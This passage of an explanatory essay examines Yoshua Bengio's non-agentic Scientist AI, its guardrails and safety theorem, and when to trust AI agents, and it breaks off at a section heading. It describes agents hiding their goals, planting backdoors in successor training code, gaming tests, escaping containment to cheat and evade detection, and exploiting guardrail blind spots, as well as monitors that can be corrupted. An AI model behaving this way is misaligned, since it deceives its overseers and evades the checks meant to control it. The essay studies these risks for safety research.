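# When to move from a non-agentic AI predictor to trusted AI agents

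## Predictors, agents and the step between them

In AI safety research, a predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and has not been trained to bring about any outcome. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to reach goals. The leading AI companies increasingly focus on agents. Some researchers, most prominently the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, would rather build a very capable predictor first and then use its forecasts to decide which agents to build and how far to trust them. This proposal raises several questions about the move to agents: what evidence developers should have first, whether they can make the move gradually or undo it, whether competition will push them into it too early, and whether they need to make it at all.

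Suppose an engineer at an online payment company has written a change to its software. A predictor receives the text of the change and the history of earlier changes and failures, and estimates the chance that installing the change will cause an outage within a day, say 3%. An agent with the same information is instructed to keep the service fast. It writes its own change, installs it, measures the result and tries again. A wrong prediction can't affect the service until an engineer acts on it, but a mistake by the agent may take the service down before an engineer can step in.

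Engineers may cancel the change because of the number, so predictors, like agents, can affect the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by what determines their answers. A predictor, as the paper defines it, can forecast what agents will do and even what its own answer will lead to, but that answer depends only on the evidence and on how well training has fitted the system to it. An agent might return 1% instead of 3% because engineers install changes with low numbers and an installed change serves its goal.

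### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means having preferences about how the world turns out.

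Goal-directedness is the hardest of these properties to define, but the paper gives a fairly precise test, which is whether the system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program favours winning. A classifier trained with the usual log-likelihood score, which rewards high probability on whatever turned out to be true, favours no outcome, but giving one class double weight would create a preference. The payment company might well want to do something similar as a precaution, by doubling the penalty for missed outages when it trains its outage model. By this definition, the model would then have a preference, and its 3% would no longer mean a three-in-a-hundred chance of an outage. Bengio's design keeps such caution out of the predictor and puts it in a threshold that people set separately.

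Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangers of losing control of an AI system require all three components, intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk. Their design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and limits affordances to computing probabilities, but it leaves intelligence free to grow. Although one restriction should be enough by their own argument, they impose two because agency comes in degrees and they want some redundancy.

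Other researchers divide agency differently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) deliberately leaves out intelligence. Its dimensions are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it gets without asking a human) and goal persistence (whether it keeps pursuing a goal when the first attempts fail). An inspector could look for these traits in an agent already in use, so the scheme is probably more useful to regulators than to someone designing a predictor.

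*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that an AI system may pursue goals even if none of its components is an agent. Developers who proved that a predictor has no goals would therefore still know little about whether a system built around it has any.

### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI is a design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and now develop at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. It resembles older proposals for "oracle" AIs that only answer questions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) identifies two choices as the most important to the design, one about the data and one about the training.

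The training data separates claims from facts. Suppose an engineer wrote in a forum, "This update is safe." The data records that this engineer wrote those words, in that place, on that date. Whether the update is safe is a separate statement with an unknown truth value, and the predictor has to infer its probability. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proven statements, and hypotheses still in question are written in plain factual form. This is meant to avoid imitation, since a model that learns to continue human text learns to produce what people write, including flattery and self-interest. If the model instead has to explain why the engineer wrote the sentence, it can weigh several causes, such as the update being safe or the engineer having a deadline.

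The predictor learns from these records to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Here P₀ denotes the starting probabilities and Dₙ the data, a set of n records. The posterior Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ) is the correct probability of statement y in context x for someone who started from P₀ and took full account of Dₙ. The predictor's output, Q(y | x), estimates this posterior. For hard questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as "the change touches the database that failed in March". The predictor assigns each statement a probability and averages over them. An auditor can also read these statements and their probabilities.

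Under a rule LawZero calls consequence invariance, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The dataset stays fixed during a training run. If the software change causes an outage, the record of it may go into a larger dataset for a later run, but nobody may use it to choose between versions of the present predictor. If the payment company's staff instead kept whichever version led to the fewest outages, they would be selecting for warnings that make engineers stop, and false warnings can do that too.

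Bengio and colleagues call this kind of predictor honest, meaning calibrated and non-strategic. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen one time in ten. An honest predictor can still be wrong because of thin data, bad starting probabilities or too little computing power. Their 2026 theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it rests on stated assumptions and applies only to the predictor.

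The predictor reaches the outside world through a scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable code that calls the predictor repeatedly and acts on its answers. Part of that code is a guardrail, which blocks an output or action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. In the formal version, people specify a harm H in advance, and the guardrail compares the probability of H if the system goes ahead with the probability of H if it holds back. It blocks whenever the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

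The paper applies the guardrail to the release of a prediction, but the same calculation works for the software change. Suppose the chance of an outage today is 1% without the change and 3% with it. The log-odds are about −4.60 and −3.48, a rise of 1.12, so the guardrail blocks the change if α is 1 and allows it if α is 1.5. The predictor doesn't determine which threshold is right. The comparison also assumes that holding back is the safe option, which is sometimes false. For example, if the change closes a security hole, leaving it out carries its own risk. The paper calls for a separate analysis of the threshold in such cases and, for agents, a cautious default action to fall back on.

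### Four steps that often run together

"Using a predictor to get safe agents" can mean any of four things, which require very different amounts of trust.

The most modest use of a predictor is taking advice. The engineer reads the 3% forecast and decides whether to install the change. Scientists can also take advice this way, for example by asking which of several hypotheses best explains a set of measurements. A bad forecast can do damage if people believe it, but taking advice doesn't create an agent or give one any power. An engineer who asks which of three agent designs looks least dangerous is still only taking advice until somebody builds one.

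A company can also use the predictor as a guardrail on agents that other people have built. Another developer's agent writes the software change, the predictor estimates the probability that the change will cause a specified harm, and the guardrail code blocks the change or lets it pass. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes this as Scientist AI's first use, with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems it would check. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues added that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since otherwise the agent may find a way around it.

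A handoff is a decision to build agents, or give them more power, based on a predictor's verdicts. Adding a guardrail to an agent that would have run anyway with the same permissions is not a handoff, because the guardrail only takes options away. But suppose the payment company used to have an engineer approve every change, and now lets the agent install changes unattended at night because the guardrail is in place. That is a handoff, even though nobody has built anything new. Such cases will be common if guardrails work, and the 2025 paper lists the safe deployment of agents among the uses of a guardrail.

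Building an agent from the predictor is already a handoff. A scaffold of code asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and asks again. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user might set up this loop "intentionally or inadvertently". By 2026 a guarded version of it was the intended place for whatever agency the system needs. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates benefits, harms and uncertainty before any consequential action goes ahead. Bengio and colleagues also require that every choice the scaffold makes follow explicit, audited criteria.

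Those are real differences from the 2025 loop, but two difficulties remain. The first is the point in *Discovering Agents* about wholes and parts. The code may be readable and do little more than "ask for the best action, check it, do it", while all the strategy is in the answers. The second, which the 2026 paper itself raises, is that small risks accumulate. Suppose ten software changes each raise the log-odds of an outage by 0.3. Each increase falls well below a threshold of 1, but if the increases add up, the ten changes together raise the chance of an outage from 1% to about 17%. A deployment would need a limit on total risk as well as on each action, and the paper leaves the details to future work. Its safety argument does not extend to agentic scaffolds.

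The last of the four, training a new agent to a design that the predictor has approved, requires the most trust. It fits the hope, expressed in the 2025 paper, that Scientist AI could help researchers build superintelligent systems more safely. Developers would describe a design and a training method, ask for the probability that the resulting agent causes some specified harm, and go ahead if that probability is low enough. This is also a handoff, but it differs from assembly. In an assembled agent, the goal is written in the scaffold, where people can read it, and the predictor checks each consequential action. A newly trained agent carries whatever goals it has learned in its internal parameters and can run without a predictor.

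Moreover, the verdict concerned a plan. The 2025 paper describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI behaves as intended throughout training and testing but has learned a goal that makes it behave differently once in use. The verdict would be useful here only if it predicted that failure.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Developers have already put capable agents into wide use without waiting for a predictor. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, without authorisation. Bengio regards this kind of autonomous action as the central threat, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an AFP interview in The Korea Times.

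Nobody has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what, and they list empirical validation as future work. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. The 2025 research plan had a short-term track, to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and a long-term track, to train a predictor from scratch. If the first products come from the short-term track, they will start from a model that learned by imitating people, and quite possibly from rewards for pleasing people, so the 2026 safety argument would not cover them.

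Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero's first donors gave US$30 million. Be Giant puts the figure at $40 million, which is roughly the same sum if those dollars are Canadian. The Gates Foundation later gave a large grant. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named this line of research as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

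On 16 September the two governments announced joint funding of up to C$300 million, about US$216 million. The "up to" comes from LawZero (2026), and some press accounts dropped it. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero has said it chose the non-profit form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, but two governments have now promised it several times what its first donors gave.

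Having predictors without agents is therefore no longer an option, if it ever was. Companies and governments still decide which agents to trust with longer unattended runs, wider access or the design of other AI systems, and what evidence to ask for first. A Scientist AI's assessments cannot yet be part of that evidence, because no full-scale system exists and there is no record of past assessments to check.

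## The case for validating a predictor first

Bengio argues for starting with a predictor because developers will need advice they can trust. Before anyone builds an agent more capable than people, somebody has to judge whether its design is safe, and human judgement alone will probably not be enough. The judge will be an AI system, or will rely heavily on one, so Bengio wants that system to have no stake in the answer.

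Bengio and colleagues make this argument at the end of their 2025 paper, in a short passage on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. They want a predictor to help scientists find out whether and how anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, or whether there are fundamental reasons why nobody can, especially as computing power grows. The predictor might therefore give scientists reason never to move to such agents.

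Two other questions in the passage are whether the assurance could be absolute or only probabilistic, and whether research could proceed so that scientists have strong assurance, at each step, that the next one won't be disastrous. Red-teamers would need to try hard to make any proposed design fail, and to consider how it would hold up as the system became more intelligent.

Much of this work is choosing experiments, and the 2025 paper describes how a predictor could help by estimating how much each candidate experiment would reduce uncertainty between competing theories, called the information gain. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that a certain training method does or doesn't leave agents with a hidden goal. In one test, an agent with the hidden goal would misbehave 80% of the time and an agent without it 10%. In another test, the figures are 50% and 40%. One bit of information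 would settle the question. The first test yields about 0.40 bits on average and the second less than 0.01, so the researchers should run the first. They run it themselves, add the result to the data and ask the predictor again.

The percentages would have to come from the predictor, though, and it would have little relevant data on agents far more capable than any that exist. An honest predictor would then give vague answers, which would be safe but not very useful.

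Bengio and colleagues also argue that humanity may need a superintelligent agent for defence. A hostile group could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and regulations and treaties can make this less likely but can't rule it out. Building an agent for this purpose involves time pressure, because the agent would have to be ready before an attack.

### Why an untrusted agent cannot give the advice

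An agent with goals of its own may give advice that serves those goals. This is the 2025 paper's objection to companies asking the very capable agents they already have how to build safe successors. Such an agent might, for example, propose code with back doors that people can't detect. Suppose the payment company asks its agent to write the training code for the next agent, and one line of that code has no effect until a particular string of characters appears in the new agent's input. The engineers test the new agent, find that it works well, and install it, because their tests can catch ordinary faults but not this one.

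A long record of good advice isn't strong evidence that an agent is honest either. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent weaker than its supervisors does best by hiding its goals until it can achieve them. We should therefore expect years of good answers from both an honest agent and a patient dishonest one. Tests have the same problem. Bengio said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that the most advanced systems now know when someone is testing them and change their behaviour to pass.

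Events in 2026 have made the worry less hypothetical. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents show that capable agents sometimes conceal what they are doing, which is enough to make their advice on designing other agents hard to rely on. They don't show that an agent has sabotaged advice about safety.

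The same applies to using an agent as its own monitor. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, said that Anthropic had its Mythos model monitor Mythos, and asked why a company that doesn't trust a model should trust it in that role. Bengio agreed and compared a dishonest monitor to a prison guard the prisoners can corrupt.

The objection doesn't apply to advice that can be checked independently. If a separate program can check every line of an agent's mathematical proof, the agent's motives don't matter. But before a handoff, developers would need advice on whether a new agent will behave well over years of use, and nobody can check that advice in the same way.

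Bengio says nobody has strong assurance that the companies' present methods will work, though he doesn't claim they are bound to fail. He says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him, and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. He wants both approaches to continue, but he asks companies to stop using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI.

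### From guardrail to agent

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues mentioned a Scientist AI "turned into an agent" only in passing, as a possible starting point for agents with stronger safety guarantees. By April 2026 such an agent had become the second stage of the research programme. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had talked a lot about predictors without goals and could have communicated the idea better, because the world is demanding agents. The guardrail still comes first, followed by the agentic Scientist AI, which he thinks might take "more years than months".

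The agent would be a version of the loop described earlier. Code would ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to cause harm, then carry out the best one. A rule for choosing actions in this way is called a policy. Wiblin recalled that people used to object to the plan because this made a predictor too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio now proposes to convert it deliberately, while keeping the predictor's safety properties.

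Selecting the best action also selects for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the payment company's agent considers 10,000 software changes that would speed up the service. A hundred of them are harmful shortcuts, such as skipping the backup, and these speed it up the most. The guardrail catches 99 of the shortcuts and passes all the harmless changes. An agent that chose at random among the 9,901 changes that passed would almost never choose the remaining shortcut, but an agent that chooses the change with the largest speedup will choose it every time.

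Bengio likens this to jailbreaking, in which people craft inputs that make a chatbot break its safety rules. If developers train the agent separately by rewarding it for results, and the agent sees which actions the guardrail has rejected, it may learn which harmful actions the guardrail misses. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because every neural network makes some errors and a good enough adversary will find them.

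His solution is to use one network as both the policy and the guardrail, and to train them together. The network estimates how reliable each of its probabilities is, so the system can reject an action when the harm estimate is unreliable. Developers can also train the policy not to strongly favor actions whose harm estimates are uncertain. For the shortcut that got through, the network might estimate a 2% chance of harm but give a plausible range of 0 to 60%. The policy would then learn to avoid that change, even if it made the service much faster.

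This deals with errors that the network's data gives some reason to suspect. If nothing in the data shows a missing backup causing trouble, the network may be confident and wrong. Both parts draw on the same knowledge, so the shortcut will look both fast and safe. Bengio said the uncertainty estimates improve the odds and that his formal guarantee doesn't depend on them.

An agentic Scientist AI would also be checking itself, which is in some tension with his criticism of Mythos. Presumably he would answer that the trouble with Mythos is possible dishonesty, and that using one network as both agent and guardrail does no harm if the network is honest. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the network's honesty. A separate guardrail gives people a second check if the agent turns out to be untrustworthy. Without one, they would want the evidence for the network's honesty before they let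 it act.

### The "anytime" plan and its two demonstrations

Nobody knows when agents will become too dangerous to control. Bengio and colleagues are therefore pursuing the short-term and long-term tracks of their plan in parallel, so that the best available system is ready whenever people need it. They call this anytime preparedness. In the interview, Bengio described the early versions as "scrappy" systems that probably won't satisfy the conditions of the mathematics. He hopes companies will add them as a guardrail to their existing monitors and reduce the risk enough to allow time for the agentic version.

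Bengio expects the guardrail to need less computing power than a full model because it specialises in predicting harm. But the guardrail is also required to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. To meet both conditions, a specialised model would have to recognise harm as well as a larger general one, including in plans that the smaller model might struggle to understand.

LawZero plans two kinds of demonstration, which differ mainly in where training starts. One trains small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), from scratch on the new kind of data. Because these models will be too small to compete with commercial systems, LawZero would compare the honesty and capability of each with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same underlying text.

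The other demonstration takes a large existing model, preferably one that has not yet had reinforcement learning (training by reward), and continues its training with the Scientist AI objective and data. The team would measure deception during this fine-tuning and hopes it will fall steadily without a loss of capability. However, LawZero found that most of the open-weight models it tried, whose weights anyone can download, score lower on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores therefore wouldn't show that making a model more honest makes it less capable, and the team needs a better measure of capability.

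Fine-tuning a pretrained language model loses the mathematical guarantee because the proof assumes that training starts from a network with random weights. Such a network can't carry out a plan, and the proof depends on dangerous predictors being very rare among networks like it. A large language model has already learned to imitate people, and no comparable argument shows that dangerous predictors are rare among the networks that further training would produce from it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out starting from a pretrained language model, although they accept that fine-tuning experiments could provide evidence that their method is safer than the usual one. Bengio himself guesses that a fine-tuned model will "probably" be fine anyway.

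Even if both demonstrations succeeded, they would not show that a capable predictor meeting the conditions of the proof is honest. The small models could meet those conditions but might be honest only because they are too weak to deceive anyone. The large models would be capable enough for a meaningful test, but they would not meet the conditions. A full-scale predictor trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars, by Bengio's estimate, and a company or a group of governments would have to pay for it.

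### The theorem step by step

The 2026 theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor whose answers lead to serious harm, even with a guardrail in place. People first describe the harm, H, in ordinary language. In one of the paper's examples, H is that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. In another, H is that a single actor has gained more than a specified share of economic, computing or political resources. Choosing H well is hard, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. If the wording of H is ambiguous, an honest predictor should give some weight to each reading, so a dangerous reading raises the estimated risk.

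The guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the predicted log-odds of H by α or more. Because α applies to one answer at a time, the theorem needs another threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use. Imagine two futures, one in which the predictor Q answers questions from behind its guardrail and one in which it never answers anything. The residual risk of Q is the increase in the log-odds of H from the silent future to the answering one:

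a_H(Q) = log-odds of H if guarded Q answers − log-odds of H if Q stays silent,

or zero if that difference is negative. If H has a 0.1% chance in the silent future and A_safe is 0.7, the predictor's answers may raise the chance to about 0.2%. A predictor is dangerous, by definition, if its residual risk is greater than A_safe.

The probabilities in this definition come from Pₙ, the posterior that training aims at, rather than from Q, so a predictor can't qualify as safe by underestimating its own risk. But Pₙ can differ from the real world. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, Pₙ won't reflect it, and a predictor that triggers that hazard still won't count as dangerous.

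The rest of the theorem is about training. The training loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from Pₙ, and reaches zero only when they agree completely. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Each band contains some share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks, and R_shell is the largest such share in any band. Training may increase the share within a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so. The result is

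probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times the share before, which is at most R_shell. Since this holds in every band, it also holds for the average across bands. If no band started with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem is therefore informative only if both factors are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but have not proved.

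On R_shell, they argue that serious harm takes coordination. To bring about H, a predictor would have to give many false "safe" verdicts that fit together, or a few that are very far off, while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in use. Most ways a predictor can be wrong have nothing to do with H. As for C_bad, training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous ones. It could still drift that way by accident if some property that training favours happened to correlate with danger.

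An appendix turns this into a sharper estimate for each band. In simplified notation, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most

exp(K + M + ln N − dΨ).

d is roughly the number of questions that a predictor can answer well or badly, and Ψ measures how unusual the harmful pattern of errors is, per question. N is the number of patterns that would bring about H. M accounts for a starting distribution that favours dangerous predictors, and K for training that favours them by accident. The terms in N, M and K should depend on how many errors the harm requires, while d is astronomically large, so dΨ should easily outweigh them. But Bengio and colleagues point out that if the harmful errors barely affect the loss, Ψ can become very small, removing most of the protection.

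### The chatbot example and independence

To give a sense of scale, the paper imagines a predictor serving as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to a number of users who were healthy to begin with. Harming them would take a long, gradual influence on each one, and the guardrail would have to misjudge it as safe again and again. With 100 users and 100 critical turns of conversation each, that makes 10,000 wrong verdicts. Suppose that one predictor in a hundred makes any given error. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

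(10⁻²)^(10⁴) = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the true share, whatever its value.

The warning is important because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in a hundred has failed to learn that constant flattery can harm a vulnerable person. It may then misjudge nearly all of the 10,000 turns in the same way, in which case the share of dangerous predictors is close to one in a hundred. The exponent of 20,000 came entirely from assuming that errors on different turns are independent.

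The paper gives a partial answer. An error that broad should raise the training loss and move the predictor into a worse band than the one where training ends up, provided training gives at least a minimum weight to questions about harm. But the main bound uses the worst band, so moving the flawed predictors to another band doesn't reduce it. The answer works better for the appendix's version, which weights each band by how often training lands there. Even then, someone has to choose the minimum weight, and the paper doesn't specify one.

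If the data contain nothing about the harm that flattery can do, Pₙ won't reflect it either. The predictor's error is then an honest mistake, which the theorem doesn't count as dangerous even though it still harms users.

### What the theorem would license

If both factors really are tiny, the payment company can be almost certain that its training run did not produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. It then has good reason to prefer this predictor to an agent as an adviser, but it still does not know whether any particular verdict is correct.

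This is a serious limitation for a handoff. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and they set aside honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. But a company might approve a new agent on the basis of one prediction about a kind of system nobody had built, for which data would be scarce. If that prediction were even moderately wrong, the approved agent could go on to cause the harm itself. At the chatbot example's error rate, the relevant probability would be one in a hundred instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

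The proof does not cover the agentic Scientist AI either, although Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics shows how to build a safe agent. Extending the proof may not be straightforward. An agent has to select actions for their consequences, and according to the paper, training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design tries to remove. Bengio proposes training the policy on records of what happened when any agent or person took some action, without rewarding the network for results. LawZero has not yet shown whether this yields agents as capable as the ones companies sell today.

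The theorem doesn't cover misuse either. Anyone who controlled an honest predictor could remove its guardrail or use its answers to plan harm. Bengio now sees a technical way to prevent accidental loss of control, so he thinks a small group using AI to build a dictatorship is probably the more likely catastrophe. The theorem also applies to only one predictor at a time. If a company used one predictor to approve an agent's design and another to check its actions, it would need a separate argument that the two were safe together.

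Even with a perfect predictor, the total risk from all the answers that an ideal guardrail releases must also stay below A_safe. Small permitted risks can add up, so Bengio and colleagues say that people must check or assume this condition for each use. If the condition did not hold, a predictor that agreed with Pₙ on every question would itself count as dangerous.

The company couldn't confirm that the two factors are tiny by measuring them, because, as the paper acknowledges, neither can be computed directly in practice. Measuring R_shell would mean generating random networks until a good number of them happened to predict as well as a trained one, then counting the dangerous ones, which would take far more computing power than anyone has. Testers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding counterexamples, but finding none would not confirm it. The theorem is therefore a fairly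 good reason to train predictors in this way, but it can't certify the predictor that a given training run produces.

### Which conditions for a handoff are settled

Most of Bengio and colleagues' conditions concern training the predictor from scratch, on data that separate claims from facts, and without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The code around it needs audited criteria and, for agents, a cautious default. An outside inspector could check much of this from the code and records of the training run.

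They also say that people must decide how much risk to accept, but are less clear about which people. Bengio said in the interview that society should choose the guardrail's threshold, and that it should depend on the kind of harm. In the paper, the system's designer fixes A_safe. The Korea Times reported that, in a September interview with AFP, he called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards to govern AI, which suggests that he wouldn't want to let a company choose the threshold. The choice also matters technically, because a stricter A_safe makes more predictors count as dangerous, which may raise R_shell and weaken the guarantee.

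In the interview, Bengio comes closest to giving a numerical standard when he says that safety should be on the scale of 99.999% as developers approach superintelligence. He is speaking only about deceptive behaviour, so the figure would allow a one-in-100,000 chance that a system deceives people. It does not translate into a value for A_safe, which limits how much a deployed predictor may add to the risk of a chosen harm.

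Most of what a company would need to know before moving from a predictor to an agent is still unknown. The 2025 paper calls for strong assurance at each step, and Bengio wants the bar "really, really high" before an AI designs its successor, but neither specifies a test that a predictor could pass or fail. It is also unclear whether good verdicts on software changes would be evidence that a predictor can judge whole new agents, or whether developers would have to repeat validation after training the same network to act. LawZero's programme puts the guardrail before the agent because it is easier to build and useful sooner, but the programme does not specify how well the guardrail must have performed before work on the agent goes ahead.

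## The case that general agents are unnecessary

If developers didn't need general agents, which can pursue goals across almost any kind of task, they would have less need for a standard for the handoff from predictor to agents. Several researchers argue that a trustworthy predictor could deliver most of what general agents promise. People would act on its answers, and narrow tools, each built for one kind of task, would take over where people are too slow. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe in detail how scientists could do without an agent, although LawZero now plans one of its own.

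### Tools and services

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave an early version of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, a non-profit that worked on making AI agents safe. His model for a safer system was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, a tool of this kind calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given the data, and then shows the user the result. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate an agent's two steps and leave out the second.

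Some of Karnofsky's critics pointed out that a tool may need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the tool can treat its data as fixed and list what else the user should collect, and why. People could stop reviewing a particular kind of data collection once it had a good record, which would give the tool a little agency in one area at a time.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from the services people want from AI, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. He argued that no single service requires every ability, and that if developers automate AI research, they can produce new services on demand, including superhuman ones. He therefore saw little practical reason to build one general agent that improves itself.

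Drexler doesn't object to narrow agents. A self-driving car is one, but it doesn't have to learn on its own or change its own goals. If a thousand cars share what they record, the manufacturer collects experience a thousand times as fast as it would from one car, and can test each update before sending it out.

Drexler also discusses an example from the researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. He answers that nobody needs to assign cancer research as one task. Separate systems can model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while people allocate the money, approve experiments on living subjects and treat patients. None of these systems needs a complete definition of human welfare, and the law already requires human oversight of much of the work.

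Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would make the restriction compulsory. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) calls for a halt before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay's website defines as combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only two of these would be legal but closely managed, so a general and very intelligent predictor would be allowed if it had no autonomy.

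In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback. But people who wait can still build a safe AGI later, and he thinks almost everyone would live to benefit, whereas a catastrophic mistake could not be undone. The exceptions are the people who would die before the slower cures arrived. He thought the tools themselves were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025, but today's models are far more capable than those.

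### Research without an agent

Scientific research is a good test of these views because it seems to need initiative. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a cycle. The predictor proposes several theories that could explain the existing data and gives higher probabilities to those that fit well and can be stated briefly. Another component proposes experiments to help distinguish the theories. People run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. The predictor then revises its probabilities, and the cycle starts again.

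Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in some mice and not in others. One theory is that it works only on tumours with a certain mutation. Another is that it works only when the mouse has eaten. The predictor gives each theory a probability of 50%. Researchers could test the theories by giving the drug to a hungry mouse whose tumour has the mutation. If the mutation theory is right, the tumour has an 80% chance of shrinking. If the food theory is right, the chance is 20%. If the tumour shrinks, the probability of the mutation theory rises to 80%.

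The difficulty is that nobody could list all the experiments worth considering. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network, the experiment generator, to suggest experiments more often the more information they are likely to yield. To avoid calculating that amount from scratch for every candidate, they would train a second network to estimate it from simulated examples. Each example takes one candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to its probability, and draws an outcome on the assumption that the theory is true. Its score is

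log₂ (probability of the outcome under that theory / probability of the outcome averaged over all theories).

For the hungry mouse, the average probability of shrinkage is 50%. If the simulation draws the mutation theory and the tumour shrinks, the score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the tumour doesn't shrink, the score is log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.32 bits. The food theory gives the same two scores with the outcomes reversed. Since the more likely outcome occurs 80% of the time, the average score is about 0.28 bits, which is the experiment's expected information gain. The second network learns to estimate such averages without experiments on real mice.

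This arrangement still searches for the most informative experiment, which may be harmful. For example, biologists could learn a great deal from a test that made a virus more contagious. The paper therefore proposes a guardrail that checks experiments for danger and ethical problems. It also warns that some plans could produce apparent information by tampering with the source of the data, and suggests excluding them from consideration.

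For work in a single field, developers could train a smaller, specialised model on the general predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues cite protein-structure prediction as a major scientific advance that did not need an agent. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models. Nobody has shown that the full cycle works on a problem as large as cancer.

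### Do agents learn more?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in both intelligence and earnings. He expects agents to be more intelligent because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to try next. In medical trials, for example, researchers who check the results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

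The research cycle already captures part of this advantage, because each new experiment depends on the results so far, even though a person carries it out. Gwern's second point shows only that an agent could answer as well as a tool. A user also has to know that the agent is answering as well as it can, and an agent with goals of its own may have a reason to give worse answers.

Gwern's case is stronger for learning that happens inside a computer. Companies train their models on mathematics and programming by letting them try many solutions and rewarding the ones that work. The Scientist AI design gives up rewards for results in the world, so it may reason less well. Developers can't settle this until somebody trains a predictor at full scale.

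### When a person slows the work down

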